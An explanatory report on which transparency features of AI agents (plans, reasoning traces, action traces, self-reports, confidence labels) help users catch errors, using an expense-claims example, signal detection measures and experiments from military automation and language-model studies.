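# Which transparency features of AI agents help their users, and how to weigh them

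## What an agent can show its user, and what counts as a benefit

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as a browser, a file system or a code runner. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent goes on to open files, run commands, fill in forms and send messages until the task is done, often with nobody watching. Definitions differ in the details. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, required a system to work with little supervision, pursue a broad goal (in practice, make at least three tool calls on its own), change things in its environment and cope with incomplete instructions.

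Users don't see much of this work, so they have to judge it by what the interface shows them. A transparency feature is anything an agent's interface shows about what the agent is doing, has done or will do, and why. Every such feature takes some of the user's attention, so designers have to choose among them based on what each one is good for.

Suppose an accounts clerk gives an agent 100 expense claims with their receipts and the company's travel policy, and asks it to work out how much the company owes on each claim. The agent reads the receipts, converts foreign currencies, applies the policy's limits and enters 100 amounts in a payment sheet. Of these amounts, 80 are right and 20 are wrong, but the clerk does not know how many are wrong or which ones. Redoing all 100 claims by hand would find the errors, but then the agent would have saved no work. The clerk needs help finding the errors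 without redoing the claims that the agent got right.

### From the plan to the final report

The interface could show the clerk quite different things, depending on how far the work has got.

| When | Feature | In the expense example |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Plan | The steps the agent intends to take: read receipts, convert currencies, apply limits, fill in the sheet |
| Before | Questions | "Does the hotel limit include breakfast?" |
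| During | Reasoning trace: the text the model writes while working towards an answer, in full or in summary | The model's working on claim 37 |
| During | Live actions | Each receipt as the agent opens it, each amount as the agent enters it |
| During | Permission prompt: a request that the user approve one action before the agent takes it | "Email this employee about a missing receipt?" |
| After | Explanation: a justification of a result, written for the user | Why claim 37 came to $212 |
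| After | Confidence | "90% sure" beside the amount |
| After | Sources | Links to the receipt and the policy clause |
| After | Action trace: the record of the steps the agent took | Pages opened, commands run, cells changed |
| After | Self-report: the agent's own closing message | "All 100 claims processed; three had no receipt" |
| After | Unasked choices | The agent used the exchange rate on the day of the claim, not the day of the purchase |

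The earlier the clerk learns of a wrong choice, the easier it is to correct. If the plan mentions the exchange rate, one correction prevents every error of that kind. If the clerk finds out about the rate only at the end, somebody has to redo the foreign claims and, if the payments have gone out, get the money back. However, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that showing a plan helps oversight only if the plan matches what the agent will do after it gets the results of its first steps.

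People who use agents heavily seem to oversee them throughout a task. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers and found that they set limits in advance, planned together with the agent, monitored it as it ran and reviewed the result. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, so the interviews are weak evidence of how common each habit is elsewhere.

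The features also differ in where their content comes from, which is easy to overlook when they look alike on screen. The model writes the plan, the explanation and the self-report, while the software around the model produces the action trace by logging each tool call as it happens. A user can therefore check the self-report against the action trace, but it makes little sense to check the trace against the self-report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared these records in 5,851 coding sessions and found that a self-report referred to about one action in eleven. This doesn't measure dishonesty, since a summary is supposed to leave things out, but it does mean that a user who reads only the self-report learns about a small part of the work.

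An agent's stated confidence can be ambiguous. "90% sure" might mean that the agent probably read the receipt correctly, that paying the amount is unlikely to cause trouble, or that its whole procedure is sound. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* argues that even an accurate probability is of little use to someone who cannot tell which of these it describes.

AI agents do not yet share a standard set of transparency features. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues reviewed at the end of 2025, 10 provided detailed action traces with the model's reasoning visible, and 6 showed summarised reasoning without detailed records of tool use. Five offered a "watch mode" for following critical actions live. Command-line agents asked for confirmation before editing files or running commands, whereas some browser agents asked only before risky steps such as logins and payments. The review relied on public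 documentation and demonstrations, so it may miss features that companies do not describe. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 systems and identified a trade-off behind this variety, in which too little detail undermines oversight and too much overwhelms the user. Researchers had already studied this trade-off in earlier automated systems.

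### Four different benefits

A company that says a feature "helps users" could mean that more results are correct, that the work takes less time, that users understand or control the agent better, or that they trust it and like using it. A feature can improve one of these outcomes but leave another unchanged or make it worse.

Correct results are the simplest of the four. After the clerk's review, more of the 100 payments are right. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for a school group. The agent finds a price that matches the website and satisfies the request as worded, but it has assumed that all the pupils live in the state, and the teacher owes a surcharge at the door. This is an underspecified task, meaning one that leaves some choices to the agent. A result is correct for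 the user only if it satisfies the request and those choices suit the user's situation.

Any estimate of the time an agent saves has to subtract the time its user spends checking whether the output is right. Suppose a clerk has 100 claims that take five minutes each by hand. If the display lets the clerk check each claim in one minute, the batch takes 100 minutes instead of 500. If checking takes four minutes per claim, the agent saves only 100 minutes. Time saved also doesn't capture mental workload, the attention and effort that a task demands. Researchers often measure it with the NASA Task Load Index, on which people rate mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and their own performance. Cognitive load questionnaires, such as the one in *Agentic Path Maps*, distinguish the difficulty of the material (intrinsic load), the burden of a poor presentation (extraneous load) and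 the useful effort of making sense of the material (germane load).

Understanding and control have some value even when they don't change the payments. The clerk may have to account for the amounts to an auditor, or may want to stop the agent before it emails forty employees. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) distinguishes between two purposes in showing how an agent worked, which are giving the user a coherent picture of the whole task and helping them check steps that look doubtful. It also warns that adding detail can make an agent's behaviour harder to understand, so the amount of information on the screen is a poor measure of how well it serves either purpose.

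Trust and satisfaction are what people report on questionnaires. They matter commercially, and a clerk who hates the tool will stop using it. They are also by far the easiest of the four to raise.

An experiment with a web-browsing agent shows how far these outcomes can diverge. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that explicitly stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it and reported being more confident in their decisions, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve. The interface would therefore count as a success if the measure were speed, but not if it were accuracy. The added confidence was a doubtful benefit because it came without a meaningful gain in accuracy.

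Studies do not always measure the outcome that a designer needs. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of people taking advice from AI systems. Sixteen measured the accuracy of the final decision, 13 measured acceptance of wrong advice and only 8 measured rejection of right advice. These figures probably overstate how often research measures these outcomes, because the review included only studies with an objective measure of appropriate reliance and excluded those that measured only ratings or agreement. It concludes that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI when they should.

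### When trust is a benefit

The usual starting point is Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on autopilots, industrial controllers and other automated machinery. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that somebody or something will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you stand to lose. Trust influences reliance, which is a behaviour, but doesn't determine it, because time pressure, workload and self-confidence also affect whether people rely on a system. A clerk with ten minutes left before payroll closes may accept all 100 amounts even though she trusts hardly any of them.

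Lee and See judge trust by how well it matches the machine's capabilities, which they call calibration. When people trust a machine too much, they fail to step in, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course and run aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned. When people trust a machine too little, they forgo its help, as some paper-mill operators did when they rejected automatic controllers. So a feature that raises trust helps a user who trusted the agent too little but harms one who already trusted it too much, and a higher score on a trust questionnaire doesn't show which of these happened.

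Average calibration is not enough when an agent produces many outputs. If the agent gets 80 of 100 claims right, a clerk who expects that accuracy is perfectly calibrated about the batch but still doesn't know which 20 are wrong. Lee and See add two properties. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust reflects differences in capability, and specificity is whether that trust applies to a particular function or moment or only to the system as a whole. A clerk with good resolution and specificity trusts the agent on typed domestic receipts but not on handwritten foreign ones, and spends more time checking the handwritten ones. A transparency feature's value depends largely on whether it helps users make such distinctions.

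Many features raise trust without helping the user. In a survey of more than 1,400 people that Lee and See cite, the credibility of websites depended heavily on features such as response speed, a physical address and photographs of the organisation. Research articles seemed more trustworthy with a formal photograph of the author and less trustworthy with an informal one. Pilots followed a decision aid blindly more often when it included detailed pictures. A neat, confidently worded list of completed steps would probably raise a user's trust in an agent in the same way.

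Lee and See advise designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust". They distinguish trustworthy automation, which performs reliably, from trustable automation, whose workings let people judge when to rely on it. They suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes serve people better because they can follow it. In the expense example, an agent that got 85 amounts right but didn't indicate which were wrong could leave the clerk worse off than one that got 80 right and made 15 of its 20 errors easy to spot.

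People who are inclined to trust automation can still be good at catching its errors. In one experiment in Lee and See's review, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine. The result is a reason not to use a trust score as a substitute for counting the errors people catch.

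### Catching errors and discriminating between outputs

Most measurements of reliance use two rates. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the user rejects or corrects. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the user rejects. Overreliance means accepting a wrong output, so its rate is one minus the catch rate. Underreliance means rejecting a correct output, so its rate is the false alarm rate. Calibrated reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones. Calculating these rates requires knowing which outputs are wrong, so experimenters often plant the errors themselves, as *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) did with hidden and obvious defects in code. The rates also apply to intermediate products. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) computed overreliance and underreliance from people's judgements of an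 AI's plans as well as its drafts.

Now suppose the company tries two displays on the same batch of 100 claims, with these results.

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong amounts the clerk rejects, out of 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Correct amounts the clerk rejects, out of 80 | 4 | 24 |
| Catch rate | 40% | 60% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 30% |
| Right decisions, out of 100 | 84 | 68 |
| Discrimination index d' | 1.39 | 0.78 |

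Clerks using Display B catch more errors than clerks using Display A, but they also reject more correct amounts. They reject 36 amounts in total, against 12 with Display A. Accepting all 100 amounts unread would produce 80 right decisions. Display B produces fewer, so it leaves the company worse off than no review if every mistaken decision costs the same. Display A produces only 84.

The number of right decisions is also an imperfect measure, because it doesn't depend only on how well the clerk can tell correct amounts from wrong ones. A clerk who rejected 20 amounts at random would, on average, reject 4 wrong ones and 16 correct ones, and so make 68 right decisions, the same number as with Display B. If the agent were right 95 times in 100, a clerk who accepted every amount without reading anything would make 95 right decisions.

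The discrimination index, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is meant to isolate the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones. It comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from noise. The formula is

d' = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate).

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. In the model behind the formula, each amount seems more or less suspicious to the clerk, who rejects any amount above a certain threshold of suspicion. Wrong amounts seem more suspicious on average than correct ones, though the two groups overlap. d' is the distance between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations, and a d' of 0 means the clerk is guessing.

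For Display A, z(40%) is −0.253 and z(5%) is −1.645, so d' is 1.39. For Display B, z(60%) is 0.253 and z(30%) is −0.524, so d' is 0.78. Clerks using B catch more errors but are worse at telling wrong amounts from right ones, because the display makes them more willing to reject amounts without making the wrong ones stand out more.

Signal detection theory measures the threshold separately, with a criterion c equal to minus half the sum of the two z values. It is 0.95 for A and 0.14 for B, and a lower value means that clerks reject amounts more readily. Measuring the threshold separately allows a fairer comparison of the displays. If clerks with Display A lowered their threshold until they also caught 12 errors, the model predicts that they would reject about 13% of correct amounts, or roughly 10, compared with 24 for Display B. At the current thresholds, B prevents four more wrong payments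 than A but causes 20 more needless rejections, so B is the better choice if a wrong payment costs more than five times as much as a needless rejection. Telling clerks with Display A to be stricter would be better still, provided the bell-curve assumption roughly holds.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) applies the same theory to tests of how well job candidates check an AI assistant's work. The theory is useful here because a candidate who rejected everything would get full marks on a score that counted only the errors found.

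A display can shift the threshold without changing error detection. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Beyond Accuracy* by having five language models judge restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's stated criteria. The researchers varied the account of how the recommendation came about while keeping the evidence in view. The pooled catch rate never fell below 99%, but in the most susceptible model the false alarm rate rose from 58% to 96% as the account grew more detailed. The experiment did not test human reviewers, who may react differently. Still, it shows that a result like Display B's need not come from carelessness, since more information can prompt more rejection.

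A rate of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite z, so researchers commonly add one half to the count and one to the total before dividing. A clerk who catches 20 errors out of 20 then gets a catch rate of 20.5/21, or 97.6%. Some researchers also reverse the labels. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) defines a hit as accepting correct advice and a false alarm as accepting incorrect advice, so its "false alarm" is a missed error in the terms above. The reversal leaves d' unchanged.

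### How far an answer moves its reader

Accepting or rejecting suits an amount in a payment sheet. Other outputs change a belief by degrees, and for those researchers use the Weight of Advice:

Weight of Advice = (final − initial) / (shown − initial).

Suppose the clerk guesses that 10 of the claims exceed a policy limit, the agent reports 30, and the clerk settles on 22. The weight is (22 − 10) / (30 − 10), or 0.6. A value of 0 means the clerk ignored the agent, and 1 means the clerk adopted its figure. A negative value means the clerk moved away from the agent's figure. If the clerk's guess already equals the agent's figure, the measure is undefined.

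Whether a weight of 0.6 is appropriate depends on the true number. If that number is 30, the clerk relied on the agent too little, and if it is 12, the clerk relied on it far too much. *Agentic Path Maps* could treat a high weight as a sign of overreliance because its baseline condition deliberately showed people an extreme result from a range of defensible ones, so anyone who moved a long way towards it was being misled.

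The measure also requires asking people for an initial answer before they see the AI's output. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants first decided alone and then could revise their answer. This lets researchers distinguish people whom the AI persuaded from people who already agreed with it. The procedure suits agents less well, because someone who hands over 100 expense claims has usually formed no view about claim 37. Asking for a view first makes the participant do part of the work that the agent was supposed to take over.

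## How much detail to show: findings from earlier automated systems

Before language models, the machines that acted on people's behalf were mostly autopilots, plant controllers and unmanned vehicles. Their designers also had to decide how much to display. Much of the research on that choice came from military laboratories, which wanted one operator to supervise several vehicles at once. That operator can't watch every vehicle closely and has to judge from a screen whether to accept the planning software's proposals.

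### Three levels of information

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sorts what such a screen could show into three levels. It adapts Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person follows a changing situation by perceiving its elements, understanding what they mean together and projecting what will happen next. Level 1 covers the agent's goals, current state and proposed actions. Level 2 adds its reasons, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 adds the outcomes it predicts and how uncertain they are.

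Suppose an operator supervises a drone, a boat and a ground robot, and the agent proposes sending the drone to search a stretch of coast. A map built from the display ideas that Chen and colleagues collected could show all three levels:

| Level | What the operator sees on the map |
|---|---|
| 1: what | Each vehicle's position, speed and fuel, the goal of the search, and the drone's route as a dashed line that turns solid once the operator confirms it |
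| 2: why | Larger icons for vehicles that would arrive sooner and fainter icons for vehicles with unsuitable equipment, so that a large, faint boat means "close, but lacks the right sensor" |
| 3: what next | The expected finishing time, the chance of success, a wide band around the route where the drone may drift, and a warning colour on an old weather report |

An AI agent's plan and live actions belong to level 1, its explanations and reasoning traces to level 2, and its stated confidence to level 3. The model has no separate level for a record of finished work, which is mostly what the clerk with 100 expense claims has to review.

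The levels need not build on one another. An operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely result, and can skip the reasons. Chen and colleagues did not expect transparency to raise trust, since an operator who learns that an agent is unreliable should trust it less. They expected workload to rise because the operator has more to read, although a display can offset some of this by doing calculations the operator would otherwise do.

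An air traffic control experiment, described in a review of earlier research, gives reason for caution about adding detail. Showing the range of uncertainty around an aircraft's speed and heading worked better than showing a single probability, with or without the logic behind it. Adding the aircraft's projected path did not significantly improve accuracy further.

### The first experiments

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports an early test of the model. Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as its second choice. Each participant completed eight missions on each of three displays. In three of every eight missions, Plan A was the wrong choice because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence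 report. Participants received messages with this kind of information, so they could catch the errors.

The simplest display gave only the plan. The next added the reasons for it, in a text box and a wheel-shaped graphic whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and coverage. The fullest also marked uncertainty, using see-through wedges and icons, and statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research agency, gives the acceptance and rejection rates.

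| | Plan only | Plan and reasons | Plan, reasons and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted | about 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected (catch rate) | about 55% | 67% | 81% |
| Right decisions overall | about 68% | about 80% | about 86% |
| Discrimination index d' | about 0.8 | about 1.6 | about 2.1 |
| Trust in the agent's recommendations | lowest | not reliably different from the others | higher than with the plan only |
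| Workload | no reliable difference | no reliable difference | no reliable difference |
| Response time | no reliable difference | no reliable difference | no reliable difference |

The plan-only percentages come from subtracting the gains that Bhaskara reports. The overall accuracy and d' are rough because they are calculated here from group averages. Participants who saw only the plan did little better than if they had accepted every recommendation unread, which would have made 62.5% of their decisions right.

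Giving reasons helped participants both accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. Adding information about uncertainty raised the rate at which they rejected incorrect recommendations by another 14 points, without reliably changing how often they accepted correct ones. The d' values suggest that participants became better at telling good recommendations from bad ones, not just more suspicious. Earlier research had found that transparency improved performance but added work and slowed responses, so Mercado and colleagues presented their result as evidence that transparency could improve performance without these drawbacks.

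Other early experiments had mixed results for the fullest display. In one that Bhaskara describes, Julia Wright and colleagues had participants guide a convoy while an agent suggested changes of route. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the agent gave its reason, such as dense fog, than when it gave none. When the display also stated the age of the fog report, the improvement disappeared. Participants reported the most trust in the fullest display and the least in the one that gave only the reason, so a designer choosing by trust score would have rejected the display that led to the fewest wrong acceptances.

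In another experiment from that period, participants monitored a robot travelling with a squad of soldiers. They understood the robot better when the display showed predicted outcomes, but when it also showed uncertainty, their scores no longer differed reliably from scores with simpler displays. *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness* (Daronnat, 2022) reports an online experiment with 180 people in which level 1 explanations led to better task performance and level 2 explanations led to more trust.

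*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) adds to the evidence for transparency from Mercado and colleagues. In its experiment, 131 students each completed up to 200 vehicle missions, half with a sparse display and half with a full one. The automation's advice was right 75% of the time. With the full display, participants used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported less workload. Labels rating the automation as "somewhat" or "highly" confident brought no overall benefit.

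Some of that improvement may have come from help with the arithmetic. Participants had 25 seconds to combine travel time, fuel use, the risk of discovery and the effects of weather, and the full display showed the automation's calculations. That help is useful, but it is not the same as helping people judge whether the agent is reliable. The same article cites two earlier experiments in which transparency helped mostly because people accepted more correct advice, and another in which it made people worse at rejecting wrong advice.

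### Why the reviews disagree

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) is a systematic review of 17 controlled experiments on transparency in safety-critical work. *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) statistically combines the results of separate studies. The 2024 vehicle article cites both as evidence that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without requiring more time or effort.

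In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. A summary of Rajabiyazdi's talk for TorCHI, a Toronto human-computer interaction research group, reports little evidence for transparency as a general principle and contradictory results even in similar settings.

The two conclusions are compatible. An average benefit may exist even if the evidence fails to establish it, and a display can help in some settings without helping on average. If transparency raised accuracy by 12 percentage points in half of all settings and lowered it by 10 in the other half, the average gain would be one point, which would be hard to distinguish from zero with ten studies. A designer who relied on that average would miss both the settings where transparency works well and those where it does harm.

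A review's result could also depend on which studies it includes. Experiments with unmanned vehicles have often found better accuracy with more transparency, and in many of them a person chooses between two plans after seeing the factors that decide between them. A review with many such experiments would probably look more favourable to transparency than one with more varied tasks.

Reviewers' findings also depend on which displays they compare. In the convoy experiment, giving the reason reduced wrong acceptances compared with giving none, but the fullest display did not significantly reduce them. A reviewer who compared only the sparsest and fullest displays would therefore miss the clear benefit of giving the reason.

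Whether transparency appears to help also depends on which outcome is measured. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) reports that more transparency did not make decisions more accurate, but led people to check the automation less and removed the extra time they otherwise took over high-risk decisions. The experiment would therefore count differently in a review of speed than in a review of accuracy. Checking less saves effort, but it is dangerous when the advice is wrong.

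These explanations are inferences from the individual experiments, and nobody has shown how much of the disagreement each accounts for. The evidence is still enough to reject the rule that more detail is always better. It gives more support to adding information directly relevant to the user's next decision, as the reasons and uncertainty were in the study by Mercado and colleagues.

### Transparent and opaque displays for Army pilots

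*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory that tested transparency under heavy workload. The participants were 24 Army aviators who averaged about 2,590 flight hours. Each completed four ten-minute sessions on a desktop simulator, responding to warning lights, following radio instructions, keeping a moving circle on target and balancing fuel tanks at the same time. Software could take over any of these tasks when it estimated that the pilot was overloaded.

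The transparent display had an extra panel showing the pilot's estimated workload and the thresholds at which the software would step in or hand a task back. The opaque display had only the switches for automating each task. In half the sessions, the software suggested a change in automation and the pilot decided. In the other half, the software made the change itself.

Vogl and colleagues concluded that the transparent display raised workload, weakened situation awareness and did not reliably raise trust. Letting pilots decide when to switch between transparent and opaque displays improved their understanding and trust. The researchers recommended using opaque displays by default, letting pilots control the switching and providing further information on request.

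However, several of the published averages contradict the conclusions about workload and awareness. The table below combines the sessions with pilot-controlled and software-controlled switching.

| Measure | Opaque display | Transparent display |
|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Score on the warning-light task (higher is better) | 65.2 | 67.5 |
| Understanding of the current situation (higher is better) | 0.78 | 0.70 |
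| Predicting what would happen next (higher is better) | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Workload as pilots rated it (lower is better) | 61.4 | 61.0 |

The first four differences were statistically significant. The researchers treated worse scores for multitasking efficiency and warning lights as signs of higher workload. But according to the published scoring key, both scores were better with the transparent display, as was the prediction score. Only the understanding score was better with the opaque display, and the pilots' own workload ratings hardly differed. Either the table or the interpretation seems to contain an error, so the experiment is weak evidence that transparency increases workload.

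The finding about control is more consistent. Pilots scored about 0.84 on understanding when they decided which tasks to automate and 0.64 when the software decided. However, one of the questions was which tasks had recently been automated, which is easier to answer for someone who made the choice. The evidence on trust was weaker because questionnaire scores did not differ reliably. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant difference was that pilots spent less time watching the automated fuel task when they chose what to automate.

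The extra panel also differed from the displays in the vehicle experiments in that it showed when the software would take over, but not whether the software was doing a task correctly. A pilot could fully understand the takeover thresholds and still miss an error in the radio settings.

### What carries over to language-model agents

Participants in Mercado's experiment caught errors by comparing the agent's recommendation with something they knew from elsewhere. The expense clerk could do the same if the agent showed "hotel limit applied: $150" beside a claim, because a clerk who knew that the limit had changed last week would spot the mistake. The clerk couldn't make that comparison if the agent said only that it "checked the travel policy".

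The limits of human attention also apply to people using AI agents. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice about vehicles. Transparency improved accuracy but did not offset the harm done by the shorter deadline. *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) found that transparency improved accuracy only for people who scored higher on a measure of attention. A clerk rushing to finish before payroll closes may get little help from a display that worked well in an unhurried test.

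The older results, however, depend on the displayed reasons being true. Designers had decided in advance which factors to show, and in Mercado's experiment the supporting information was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. A language model writes a new justification each time, and that justification may be wrong. The increase in the catch rate from 55% to 67% therefore may not hold for reasons that a model generates. Showing uncertainty raises a similar problem. A designer who knew that fog affects a vehicle's speed could build a warning about it, but an agent working on an underspecified task may not detect that it has made an assumption.

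The older findings on workload are hard to transfer to AI agents because the participants were trained and their tasks were narrow. The Army pilots had to score at least 60% on every simulator task and complete four practice runs before the experiment began. Many people start using an AI agent without that kind of training, and they give it different tasks from day to day. The vehicle displays also fitted on one screen, whereas an agent's action trace grows with the length of the job. A participant who rejected Plan A had Plan B ready to use, while a clerk who rejects an amount still has to work out the right one.

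The agents were also wrong often enough to keep people alert, in a quarter of the missions in the 2024 experiment and three-eighths in Mercado's. In earlier work by Gegoff and colleagues, described in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, transparency helped people reject wrong advice from less reliable automation but did not stop them accepting it from highly reliable automation. Gegoff and colleagues suggested that people may not have examined the information closely enough when they expected the advice to be right. A clerk whose agent gets 95 claims in 100 right would have the same reason not to look closely.

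## Whether to show the model's reasoning

Developers adopted reasoning traces because they make answers more accurate, and people only later began to treat them as explanations (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026, *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*). A trace that helps the model reach an answer may therefore do little to help a person judge that answer.

For the expense agent, the designer has four options.

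| Option | What the clerk sees for claim 37 |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | "$212" |
| Summary | "$212. Converted the hotel bill from euros and applied the nightly limit." |
| Full trace | Several hundred words of working, including a misread date that the model later corrected |
| On request | "$212", with a button that opens the summary or the full trace |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to give users a summary of their models' reasoning, whereas DeepSeek makes the full traces of its R1 model available (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*).

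### Accuracy, trust and self-assessment

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) compared the first three options in a preregistered experiment, with hypotheses fixed before data collection. In it, 559 people solved ten logic problems like those on the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with help from a chatbot. One group saw only the chatbot's answers, and another saw each answer with a summary of the reasoning. A third group saw the full trace first and then pressed a button to reveal the answer. The chatbot got five of the ten problems right, so anyone who always copied its answers would also have scored five.

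| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems participants thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the chatbot (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Enjoyment (−3 to +3) | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 43.9 | 45.6 | 45.2 |

Summaries raised trust and enjoyment compared with showing only the answer, but they did not raise the number of problems solved. This is the experiment's cleanest comparison because both groups used OpenAI's GPT-5.

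The full-trace group solved about 0.7 fewer problems than the answer-only group, but it also used a different model. OpenAI doesn't release GPT-5's full traces, so the researchers used gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model that anyone can download. They chose problems on which both models scored the same, but the two models write differently, and GPT-5 may have handled participants' follow-up questions better. The result is good evidence that long traces from gpt-oss-20b, shown before the answer, left people worse off, but weaker evidence against full traces in general.

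People in all three groups overestimated their scores, and those who saw the full trace did so most, by 2.4 problems on average. Seeing the reasoning also did not help people tell which of their answers were right. In every group, confidence was only about 5 to 7 points out of 100 higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones.

Participants' descriptions of how they worked suggest why. In the full-trace group, 35% mostly took their answers from the chatbot, versus 28% in the summary group. Only 21% of the full-trace group worked out an answer first and then compared it with the chatbot's reasoning, versus 29% of the summary group. Some people found the full traces too long to read, and one asked the chatbot to "dumb it down".

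Palod and colleagues tested people who mostly could not check the answers themselves. They recruited high school graduates, about 25 for each display, and gave each person eight problems from India's engineering entrance exam with answers from DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for each answer they correctly judged right or wrong.

| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
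|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 60.4% | 66.0% | 75.0% |
| Wrong answers rejected (catch rate) | 45.8% | 49.0% | 46.0% |
| Discrimination index d' | about 0.2 | about 0.4 | about 0.6 |

In this sample, full reasoning traces raised acceptance of correct answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged, so they did not help people catch more errors. These figures don't support the researchers' conclusion that traces make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right. If anything, people became slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, based on d' values calculated here from the published percentages. However, each percentage rests on only about 100 judgements, so the differences could be largely chance.

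The value of a trace may depend on what its reader already knows. In the same experiment, participants who said they could not solve a problem judged correctly 47% of the time without any reasoning and 59% with the full trace. Those who said they knew the answer immediately were right 80% of the time without reasoning and 64% with the full trace, though there were few such judgements. A clerk who knows the travel policy by heart may likewise do better checking an amount against the receipt than reading the model's reasoning.

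Participants were also poor judges of when a trace had helped them. They accepted 87% of the answers when they rated the trace as helpful and 36% when they rated it as unhelpful, but their judgements were right less often in the first case (56%) than in the second (67%). A designer who collected thumbs-up ratings on reasoning traces would mostly learn which traces had persuaded people.

### When the user knows something the AI does not

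Participants in Mercado's vehicle experiment used outside information to catch errors. The clerk may likewise remember that a manager approved a higher hotel rate during a trade fair, even though the approval isn't in the policy document.

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether seeing an AI's reasoning makes people less likely to use knowledge that the AI lacks. In the preregistered experiment, 752 people acted as hiring managers and judged whether each of 40 candidates should get the job. A formula determined the right answers from ratings of each candidate's education, experience and personality fit, giving personality fit the most weight. The AI was given only the education and experience ratings.

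For the first 20 candidates, participants saw the same two ratings as the AI. For the other 20, they also saw personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have it. For each candidate, participants made an initial decision alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision. They earned money for correct decisions at both stages.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
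|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI when both had the same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement when participants also knew personality fit | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained in the second half | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Participants rightly agreed with the AI less often when they knew more than it did, but seeing its reasoning weakened this adjustment. With brief reasoning, they agreed with the AI on four more candidates in every hundred than with no reasoning. Extensive reasoning had almost the same effect, so shortening the reasoning didn't remove the problem.

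Suppose a candidate has good ratings for education and experience but a very low one for personality fit, which the participant can see and the AI can't. The AI compares the candidate with past hires, finds a close match and recommends hiring. Every step of its reasoning may be sound, given the information it had. The personality rating should decide the matter, but nothing in the AI's reasoning reminds the participant of it, and a coherent argument for hiring makes it easier to set aside. This explanation is an interpretation, since the experiment measured participants' decisions and not their thoughts.

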